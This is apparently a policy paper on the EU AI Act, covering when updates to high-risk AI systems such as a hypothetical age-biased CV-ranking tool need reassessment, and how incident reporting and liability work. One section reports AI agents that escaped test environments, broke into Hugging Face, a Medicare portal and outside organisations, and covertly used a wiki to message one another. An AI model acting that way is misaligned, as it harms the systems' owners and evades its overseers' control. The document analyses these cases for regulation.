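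This narrower reading is more sensible, because otherwise correcting almost any bug could require a new assessment. But a provider can rely on this reading only if it has checked that nothing else got worse.

In practice, a provider has to test an update before it can tell whether the update needs a new conformity assessment. Version 4.2, for example, was probably a substantial modification, but the provider could have discovered this only by comparing age groups before the release.

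Returning to version 4.1 should not require a new conformity assessment. The provider has already assessed that version, or released it as a routine update to an assessed one, and restoring it creates no new risk unless the conditions in which the tool is used have changed.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

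The CV tool does not learn by itself and changes only when the provider ships a new version, so the wording of this exception does not cover it. The definition in Article 3(23) still helps the provider because it excludes planned changes to any system. A careful provider would document planned retraining in as much detail as the exception requires, in case an authority takes a stricter view.

The provider has to plan the change in advance, but it doesn't have to predict the fault that makes the change necessary. Nobody predicted that 4.2 would disadvantage older applicants, but the provider could still have planned to retrain the model whenever monitoring showed a gap between groups. It could not add such a plan after discovering the fault, because both provisions refer to the initial assessment.

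### Four changes to the CV-ranking tool

Schnurr discusses a retailer that changes its recruitment software in several ways, and leaves most of the borderline cases open. Similar changes to the CV tool would probably come out like this:

| Change | New assessment? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A lower score for reaching the shortlist | Usually not | Whether the provider tested that range of scores |
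| Retraining on newer applications | Not if planned | Whether the data and results stay within the plan |
| A different underlying model | Probably | Whether the old evidence still applies |
| Ranking employees for promotion | Yes | The Act lists this as a separate high-risk use |

Changing the threshold can change the size of the age gap even though the model stays the same. Suppose 4.2's scores for the two age groups follow bell curves of the same width. When 20% of younger applicants pass, 16% of older ones do, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If an employer raised the threshold until only 5% of younger applicants passed, about 3.6% of older ones would pass. That is 72% of the younger group's rate, so the model would fail the rule. A provider that wants to let employers adjust the threshold freely within a range should therefore test both ends of that range.

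Retraining is routine if it uses the same kind of data and the results stay within limits the provider set at the first assessment. One limit could be that older applicants are shortlisted at no less than 95% of the rate for younger applicants. Version 4.2 would have fallen below that limit. Version 4.3 could qualify as planned retraining, unless the provider also changed what the model tries to predict or added a new kind of data, such as recorded interviews.

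If the provider replaces the underlying model, most of its earlier test results no longer describe the system. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A provider could try to plan for future models, but it would have to set limits for a model it had never seen. If another firm supplies the new model, the provider may also face the shortage of technical information that Punzi and colleagues describe.

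Adding a use is the clearest case for a new conformity assessment. If the provider adds a feature that ranks existing staff for promotion, the tool gets a new intended purpose and probably needs new data, such as performance reviews. The provider should release the repair for older applicants separately, so that the promotion feature does not delay it.

The need for a new assessment is less clear when a system's purpose expands within one listed use. Schnurr gives the example of a tool assessed for entry-level retail jobs that the company starts using for all its vacancies. Whether this requires a new assessment depends largely on how the provider described the tool's purpose. A provider that wrote "applicants for any job" would avoid a change of purpose later, but it should then have tested the tool for all types of jobs.

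Small updates can also add up. If each of eight updates lowered older applicants' rate by half a percentage point, the rate would fall from 20% to 16% without any single update looking serious. Schnurr suggests that authorities could periodically reassess whether a series of small changes had become substantial, though this would create more work for companies. A safeguard that takes less work is to compare every update with the version the provider originally assessed, as well as with the previous one.

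### When an employer or reseller becomes the provider

Employer B may prefer to repair the tool itself rather than wait for 4.3. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. B would then need its own conformity assessment, technical documentation and monitoring plan, and would have to report serious incidents.

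B does not become the provider by installing 4.3, because the original provider made that change. Adjusting the threshold within a range that the instructions allow does not make B the provider either. But B may well become the provider if it retrains the model on its own hiring records or adds a program that gives extra points to certain applicants. A reseller could also become the provider by adding software that translates CVs before the tool ranks them.

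Article 25(1)(c) covers a different case, in which someone changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it leaves the chatbot's model unchanged.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the original provider then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but must still cooperate with the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this cooperation expressly includes supplying enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. That option should not help the maker of the CV tool, because the tool was high-risk from the start.

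The transfer makes sense because the original provider cannot answer for changes it did not make. But the transfer can weaken the arrangements for warnings and fixes. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. If B retrained the tool without telling anyone, the provider might send B a fix that did not work with B's version. If the provider did know, it could argue that B was now responsible for finding and correcting faults.

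The rule also discourages employers from repairing 4.2 themselves, since they may take on these duties if they try and can avoid them all if they stop using it. This is a good result for most employers, because few could test a new model properly. A large bank with its own developers might do better than the provider, but it would also have to accept the provider's duties.

### The Commission's planned guidelines

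artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page shows that the Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification. In the explanatory text to its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission listed them as under preparation, and its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised them in the course of 2026. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

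Schnurr wants the guidelines to combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count. He also suggests sorting changes by where they occur: in the model, the software around it, safeguards such as filters, or human supervision. A change in supervision alone could make the tool more dangerous, for example if an employer stopped having recruiters check the shortlist.

The European Commission already has a model in its guidance of 27 July 2026, which explains what a substantial modification is under the Cyber Resilience Act. That Act defines the term in much the same way as the AI Act does. According to Schnurr, the test in an earlier draft of the guidance was whether an update introduces new threats, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. For a recruitment tool, the equivalent test would be whether an update creates new kinds of errors,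 or makes known errors more frequent or more harmful for any group.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed system for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

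The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will be automatic and the same for every user.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, with the criteria that the new version must meet.
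- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, a plan for software that finds nodules in lung scans could allow retraining on new scans, or use with another manufacturer's scanner. The plan could not normally allow the software to diagnose a different disease, because the software has to stay within its intended use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A significant change to the plan itself generally needs a new review.

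The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, but only a small minority of them have a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's authorisation documents show which devices have one, but not how often manufacturers have used their plans. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission, so the manufacturer normally records it only in its own files. This makes it hard to judge whether the plans have brought good updates to patients sooner or let bad ones through.

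The AI Act's exception for planned changes resembles the US system, but nobody outside the company has to review the plan for a recruitment tool. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which determines how often they or others must repeat it. The tool's provider could write a plan vague enough to cover almost any retraining. An authority could reject the plan later, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

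Even a reviewed plan covers only one product. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to warn staff if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second system bases its alarms partly on the first one's risk scores. A planned update improves those scores for elderly patients, but the warning system was tested with the old scores and may now give alarms at the wrong time. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so neither provider needs a new assessment.

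### Why a provider may prefer a small patch

Schnurr warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower definition, but the concern is reasonable. If employers keep using version 4.2 during a new assessment, 60 older applicants lose a place each day. If they have gone back to 4.1, the wait doesn't cause those losses, and the provider has no good reason to skip the assessment.

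A general exemption for fixes would be dangerous because the provider decides which changes to call fixes. The provider could have described 4.2 as a correction to inaccurate shortlists.

The incentive is stronger for systems that are exempt from the Act because they were released before its cutoff date. Suppose the provider had released the CV tool in November 2027 and discovered the age gap in 2029, when version 4.1 no longer worked with its customers' other software. A small patch would raise older applicants' rate from 16% to 18%. A thorough redesign would restore it to 20%, but under Article 111(2) a significant design change would bring the tool under the whole Act. If the provider chose the patch, 30 older applicants a day, or almost 11,000 a year, would still lose a place.

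This is an inference from the text of Article 111(2), and there is no evidence yet that providers will behave this way. The critics quoted in Daily AI Bites' *EU AI Act Delays Create Regulatory Gray Zone*, including Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, object to how long the exemption can last, not to weaker repairs.

An exempt provider also cannot protect itself with a change plan, because the plan has to be part of an initial conformity assessment, which its system never had. Schnurr notes that general-purpose AI systems lack the same baseline. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an exempt provider to change as little as possible.

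Defenders of the rule have a good argument for assessing a tool after a major redesign. A tool with a new model is almost a new product, and applicants should not have less protection because it kept the old name. But this does not justify leaving the patched tool, which treats older applicants worse, without any assessment.

Other pressures reduce the problem. Employers can face discrimination claims whether or not the tool is exempt, and they may refuse to renew contracts with a provider that offers only a partial fix. The better solution would be to give private-sector systems a compliance deadline too, like the 2030 one for systems intended for public authorities. Providers would then gain much less from postponing a redesign.

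### Getting urgent fixes out sooner

An advance change plan would help most with the CV tool, and the provider can write one under current law. The plan should list the permitted kinds of retraining, name the groups to compare, set a limit for each, and require the provider to return to the previous version if the new one fails. The Commission could discourage vague plans by including sample plans for common products in its guidelines.

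Faster review would help providers that need a notified body. Under the Commission's general product guide, a provider does not have to repeat tests for parts that a modification does not affect, so a narrow repair should already need less work than a first assessment. The EU could also let a provider release a safety fix immediately, then require it to complete the assessment within, say, 30 days. The fix could not change the system's intended purpose, and the updated system would have to perform at least as well as the old version for every group tested.

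US law offers a limited precedent for releasing a safety fix before it is approved. Makers of the highest-risk medical devices can strengthen a warning or add a manufacturing quality check before the FDA approves the change, but they cannot redesign the device without waiting for approval. Retraining a model is closer to a redesign, so a similar rule for AI should require more testing before release.

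Temporarily disabling the system needs no such exception and gives the provider time to assess 4.3, though this suits a recruitment tool better than a hospital's alert system. The provider should be more careful about switching off only part of a system, because that part could be a safeguard.

Article 46 allows an authority to authorise a high-risk system before the conformity assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets (RGPD's copy of *Article 46*). Discrimination is not one of these grounds, so the provider could not use Article 46 to release 4.3 early.

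The authorisation is valid only in one member state and for a limited period, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, which is difficult to do quickly. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results.

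Medical devices and other products under Annex I, Section A cannot use Article 46 and have to rely on any exceptions in their own product laws. Article 46 is therefore available only for other systems, such as software for managing an electricity grid or prioritising emergency calls. Providers of these systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so for a small repair, finishing it could be quicker than persuading an authority in each country to let them postpone it.

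## What happens when the fault lies in a general-purpose model?

In the example so far, the provider of the CV-ranking tool caused the age gap itself by releasing version 4.2. But many companies build their products on a general-purpose AI model that another company develops and runs. A change to that model can reduce older applicants' chances even if the tool's provider has changed nothing.

### How one model spreads a fault

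Suppose version 4.1 sends each CV over the internet to a general-purpose model, which summarises the applicant's career. Version 4.1 then ranks the summaries. One night, the model's developer replaces it with a newer one that leaves out jobs from more than 15 years ago. The next day, the tool shortlists 16% of applicants over 50 instead of 20%. If nine other recruitment tools of the same size use the model in the same way, 600 older applicants a day lose a place on a shortlist instead of 60.

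The fixes for version 4.2 don't work here. Employers can't go back to version 4.1 because they are already using it, and the copy on employer B's own servers relies on the same remote model. If the developer has switched off the old model, the provider can't confirm the fault by running the same CVs through it either.

A provider can prepare for this by using a dated version of the model, which some developers offer and keep unchanged until they retire it. The provider can also run 1,000 test CVs through the tool every night and compare the rankings with saved results. A sudden shift would reveal an unannounced change, such as the one Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured in GPT-4. Because these models can answer the same question slightly differently each time, the provider first has to learn how much the rankings normally vary.

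When the developer retires a dated version, the provider has to move to another model, which will probably require a new conformity assessment. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to ask developers to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the Office did this because the CV tool's model was too good at hacking, the tool would stop working even though nobody had found a problem with its shortlists.

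Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) could make the model's developer the provider of the CV tool, because it covers any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. That would be strange, since the developer may never have heard of the tool. A court would more likely find that the developer changed its own model and that the tool's provider remains responsible for the tool.

### What the developer must tell the provider

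Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies that the article covers, as the European Commission's current text shows. The old wording already covered components, so the addition mainly makes it harder for model developers to argue that the article doesn't apply to them.

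The article doesn't explicitly require a developer to announce an update or specify how far in advance. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends that these agreements cover both information the supplier sends unprompted and information the provider requests. Updates belong in the first group, because a provider can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. His list for serious incidents includes those the supplier has learned of from other systems using the same model. The providers of the other nine recruitment tools would need that warning, which Schnurr proposes but the Act does not spell out.

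Article 73 requires the provider of the CV tool to investigate a serious incident, but as Schnurr notes, it doesn't require suppliers to help. The provider therefore depends on whatever help its agreement under Article 25(4) guarantees. It may also need the model developer's logs, since a provider that accesses a model over the internet usually can't see what the model's servers recorded.

The provider may not have a contract with the developer. If it rents the model through a cloud company, the developer may not know that the provider's tool exists. Schnurr therefore suggests passing information along existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the provider. This is more practical than asking every provider to find and sign a contract with every supplier, but a warning can get stuck at any company along the way, as it can with a reseller.

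Schnurr would also limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. He worries that suppliers could otherwise receive large numbers of vague requests, or stop serving hospitals and other high-risk customers. The worry is reasonable, but with his limit the developer in the cloud example would owe no duty under Article 25(4) to the company whose product its update broke.

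Article 53 applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on a contract. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build on the model. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. A known tendency to drop older jobs from CVs arguably belongs in this documentation. But the developer could add it to a web page without telling anyone, and Article 53 sets no deadline for the update.

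Article 53 exempts developers from this documentation duty if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption for open-source suppliers in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, so the Act still formally requires the written agreement, though a developer probably could not sign one with everyone who downloads its model.

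These duties also start at different times. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Omnibus postponed Article 25, so the provider of a recruitment tool can't rely on Article 25(4) until December 2027.

### Incident reports about the most capable models

*Article 55* also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page covers risks that come from the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". If the CV tool used a smaller model outside this definition, the model's developer would not have this reporting duty, even if many recruitment tools had the same fault.

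The Act doesn't set a number of days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines, which mostly match those in Article 73.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
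|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

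If the developer's update caused the age gap, the provider of the CV tool would probably have two days to report the discrimination as a widespread infringement, while the developer would have 15 days to report it, even though the provider would know less about the cause.

The Commission published a template for the developers' reports in November 2025. The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer can add a root cause analysis later, along with related patterns from monitoring, which may include near misses. Developers then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 has no comparable schedule for follow-up reports.

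### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known test of Article 55 so far began on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing them internally.

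OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident had to be reported under the Act, but that future ones may not have to be. The duty probably depends on whether one of the models involved is already on the market. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

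IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that Article 3(63) excludes models at that stage from the definition of a general-purpose model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the unreleased model was chiefly responsible for the breach. If those provisions cover that model, OpenAI's report might have been voluntary even in July.

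The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

The Commission has a good case when a released model is involved, or when the developer later releases the model it was testing. Its case is weaker for a model that is never released. The Code covers a model's whole life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. Legislators could settle the question by requiring a report whenever a test affects someone else's systems, whether or not the model is for sale.

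### Incidents that companies reported late or not at all

OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki for two months in spring 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI said the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Euronews (2026).

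Soares describes another case, in which OpenAI's models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report.

The Commission sent general security questions to leading AI developers in August, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

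In November, Uuk described Commission requests for further details on the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October, so these questions may come from the same letters. On 6 December, Stanciuc wrote that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

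The delay was longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, at least nine weeks later (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

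The EU's five-day deadline might not have helped Australia. The developer has five days from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement to report to the AI Office. Article 55 does not require it to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, or a government outside the EU.

### What these cases reveal about high-risk systems

In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, outsiders noticed the problem before the developer announced it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires an outside investigation. These cases support the concern that a reporting duty works poorly when the company doesn't notice a problem or can decide that an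 event doesn't have to be reported.

These cases are much weaker evidence of how often the makers of recruitment tools will report. Like the public incident collections, they include only failures that came to light. The companies involved are among the largest AI developers and report to the AI Office, whereas most makers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities under duties that do not yet apply in practice.

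The harm is also harder for the victim to notice. Hugging Face has security staff who can detect a break-in, while an applicant over 50 sees only a rejection. Recruitment providers might therefore report less than OpenAI did. But they may also face a simpler legal question, because their tools are already on the market and the research exemption does not cover them.

### Does a report lead to a warning for companies that use the model?

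Article 55 requires neither the AI Office nor the developer to warn the companies that built on a model. Article 78 makes reports under Article 55 confidential but still allows authorities to circulate warnings. A developer can recommend a warning in its report, but the Office doesn't have to issue one.

Information from providers that build on the model can also get lost. If the provider of the CV tool traces the age gap to the model, Article 20 requires it to inform its distributors and customers, but not the model's developer or competing providers. The national authority that receives the provider's report must notify the Commission, which may also have a report from the developer. The Commission could match the two reports if both name the model, but the Act does not require it to check.

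Suppose the provider confirms the fault on the fourth day and tells the developer at once, but the developer takes another 15 days to warn the providers of the other nine recruitment tools. If none of those providers compares results across age groups, their tools wrongly reject another 8,100 older applicants in those 15 days. A warning would help small providers most, since a provider whose tool is used by only ten employers needs about a month of data to detect the gap on its own.

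A developer with thousands of business customers could overwhelm them with notices that each concern only a few of them. Schnurr suggests sending sensitive details, such as security flaws, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to customers, and setting up a shared industry database of incidents. For a fault like the age gap, a short private message to customers would be enough. It could name the model version, describe the missing jobs and explain how to test for them.

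The provider of the CV tool can ask in its contract for such warnings, advance notice of updates, and access to the old model for some months after a change. The EU could legally require the warnings from developers that run their models themselves, because they know which customers use each version. Developers of models that anyone can download have no complete customer list, so they would have to publish the warnings and rely on providers to look for them.

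## Do checks before release or corrections after it prevent more harm?

The AI Act relies on both checks before release and corrections after it. The provider of the CV-ranking tool has to do both, and money spent on one is not available for the other. Economists have long studied a similar choice for factories, medicines and cars. They usually compare safety rules, which apply before an accident, with lawsuits, which follow one.

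### What decides between rules and lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors:

- whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether victims would sue it
- how much each method costs to run

A company that understands its own risks, has enough money and expects victims to sue will take reasonable care without detailed rules. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of cutting down a tree in a garden, where the threat of a lawsuit costs less than a system of permits. For air pollution, by contrast, rules cost less than having every affected person sue.

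Rules add costs to every product, including safe ones, while lawsuits cost money only after harm. But each lawsuit is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Higher damages could in theory make up for harm that nobody traces to a company. If it expects to pay for only one harm in ten, a court would have to award damages of ten times the harm in that one case. But courts in most EU countries award only enough to compensate for the harm itself.

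Shavell's other 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that society generally does best with both liability and regulation. Regulators know too little to set perfect rules, and companies take too little care when they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in the published version of their paper, also recommend using both in some cases, but for a different reason. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the company cannot be sure in advance how much care the court will expect. Let C(x) be the cost of a level of care x, A(x) the accident costs to expect at that level, and R(x) the chance that a court will find it too low. Society wants to minimise C(x) + A(x), but the company minimises:

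C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

Extra care helps the company by reducing accident costs and making a finding of fault less likely. If the company knows almost exactly what the court will expect, a little extra care greatly reduces its risk of liability, so it may take more care than society needs. If it has hardly any idea, extra care barely changes that risk and the company may escape liability anyway, so it takes too little care.

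A minimum standard set in advance can correct the shortfall. It should normally be lower than it would be without lawsuits, because the threat of liability pushes companies above the minimum. The exception is when nobody could successfully sue, because then the standard alone has to correct the shortfall. A comment posted under the same title in 2009 adds a mild assumption that the argument needs.

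### What the theory suggests for AI

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies legal tools by when they apply, what sanction they impose and who enforces them. An order to correct an AI system differs from a lawsuit in all three respects. An authority, rather than a victim, issues the order, and can do so when a system presents a risk, before anyone has suffered harm. The order prevents future harm but does not compensate victims for past harm.

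An authority can ban a bankrupt company's tool, although it cannot make the company write a fix, so the provider's finances matter less than in a lawsuit. But an order alone gives a provider little reason to be careful. If the only penalty for releasing version 4.2 were having to restore version 4.1, the provider would lose almost nothing by skipping its tests. The rest of the incentive has to come from fines, discrimination claims and lost customers.

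Both lawsuits and orders depend on somebody noticing the harm. Lawsuits use what victims know, as Shavell points out, so they work well when victims can see how the harm happened. A patient who receives ten times the right dose of a drug can usually see this, but an applicant over 50 who is left off a shortlist cannot. Kolstad and colleagues suggest relying on rules alone when many people are affected but each loses so little that they might not notice. The CV tool is a similar case, except that losing a chance at a job is not a small loss.

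Knowledge of the technology, by contrast, favors corrections after release. The provider knows its tool better than any official does, and no official could have written a rule against the particular fault in version 4.2. The Act therefore lets the provider choose its own tests and limits. But the requirement of "appropriate accuracy" may then leave a provider as unsure of what the law requires as a vague court standard would. Kolstad and colleagues assume a minimum standard that everyone knows and that an authority always enforces, and the AI Act does not yet offer either.

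### A simple model of expected harm

The choice can be put into one formula:

expected harm = chance that a defect passes the checks × harm per day × days until correction

Suppose one update in ten contains a fault like the one in version 4.2. If the provider tests each update on 500 CVs from each age group, it misses a fault of that size about 60% of the time. The chance that an update contains the fault and passes the test is 6%. If the fault causes 60 wrongful rejections a day and takes 30 days to correct, the expected harm per update is 0.06 × 60 × 30 = 108 wrongful rejections.

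| Change | Expected wrongful rejections per update |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| Half the chance of a missed defect | 54 |
| Half the time until correction | 54 |
| Both | 27 |
| Test 1,450 CVs per age group instead of 500 | 36 |
| Correct in 10 days instead of 30 | 36 |

Halving the chance of a missed defect prevents as much harm as halving the time to correction, so the provider should start with whichever is easier. The larger test is probably easier here. It needs 950 more CVs from each age group, which the employers on the provider's servers receive in about a day. To correct every copy within ten days, the provider would have to persuade 100 employers to change their software quickly.

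This argument favours testing every update rather than making the conformity assessment stricter, because a single assessment of the first version, however thorough, would leave the 6% unchanged.

The time until correction also has several parts. If the provider needs four days to confirm the fault, two to decide what to do and 24 to get the fix installed everywhere, confirming the fault twice as fast saves only two days out of 30.

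Better testing before release also reduces the benefit of faster corrections. If an update has a 6% chance of a missed defect, correcting faults a day sooner prevents an average of 3.6 wrongful rejections per update. If the chance is 2%, it prevents 1.2. Longer tests likewise prevent less harm when a company can restore an old version within minutes.

### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. If an AI system in a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the worst harm may happen the first time the fault appears, and a correction can only prevent later accidents. Money cannot fully compensate for a death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence lawsuits alone work poorly in such cases, and that the best policy may combine them with safety rules.

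Some harm can be partly reversed. If employers run the rejected CVs through version 4.1 before they fill the job, and half of the affected applicants get their place back, the lasting harm is half what the formula gives. The formula therefore understates the value of correction for recruitment and overstates it for surgery.

Unnoticed faults are a bigger problem than slow corrections. Suppose all faults do harm at the same rate, and providers correct nine out of ten after 30 days, but the tenth goes unnoticed for three years. The average time until correction is then about 137 days, and the unnoticed faults cause 80% of the harm. Correcting the noticed faults twice as fast would reduce total harm by only about 10%, so providers would prevent far more harm by looking for the faults they are missing.

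The formula also gives only an average, so it doesn't distinguish many separate faults from one shared fault. Suppose each of the 300 employers used a different tool, and each tool had a 6% chance of the fault. About 18 employers would normally be affected, and very rarely more than 30. If all 300 shared one tool, there would be a 6% chance that all of them were affected, and otherwise none would be. The average is 3.6 wrongful rejections a day in both cases.

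A shared fault is worse for applicants, because a tool that ranks someone too low at one employer does the same at the next. Hospitals that lose the same alert system on the same day may also have no spare staff to replace it. But a shared fault is easier to detect, because the provider can combine data from all the organisations that use the system.

The three parts of the formula affect one another. With a gap of one percentage point, 15 older applicants lose a place each day. An ordinary test on data from all 300 employers needs about 16 days to detect that gap, and by then almost 250 people have lost a place. With a ten-point gap, 150 people lose a place each day, but the gap would show up within hours. Small faults are also the most likely to pass the test before release, so neither checks nor monitoring can reliably stop them.

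### Medical devices approved first in Europe

Medical devices offer the best available comparison of stricter and lighter checks before release. During the period the main studies cover, the US regulator (the FDA) required evidence that the highest-risk devices were safe and effective. European notified bodies certified only the devices' safety and performance, so manufacturers could often sell in Europe with smaller trials.

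Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. They found safety alerts or recalls up to January 2016 for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, they estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first group. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

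The result is consistent with lighter checks letting more defects through, but it does not prove it. The EU-first group includes 103 devices that had no US approval, and manufacturers may have had reasons for not seeking it. Companies may also have taken their most experimental products to Europe first. Alerts show which problems somebody noticed and reported, not how many patients were harmed.

Counts of safety notices can be a misleading measure of how dangerous medical devices are. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (2012), a systematic review, reports that manufacturers' safety notices in the UK rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Companies had probably started reporting more, since devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years.

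Stricter checks also make patients wait longer for devices that would help them. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, for devices approved in both the EU and the US, the median gap between approvals was one month under the lighter US procedure but about three years for devices that needed a completely new application under the strictest US procedure.

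Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh the benefits of testing against the drawbacks of delay. They used monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small tubes that hold a heart artery open. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents and American doctors from 11, and stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier. But 20% of the stents sold only in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of those approved in the US.

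They estimated that the best policy for Europe would have been trials at least 16 months longer than the EU required, which would have raised the total benefit to patients and manufacturers by 3% to 7%. They also modelled an ideal system in which doctors learned as much from use after release as from a trial, at no extra cost. That would have raised the benefit by 15% to 18%.

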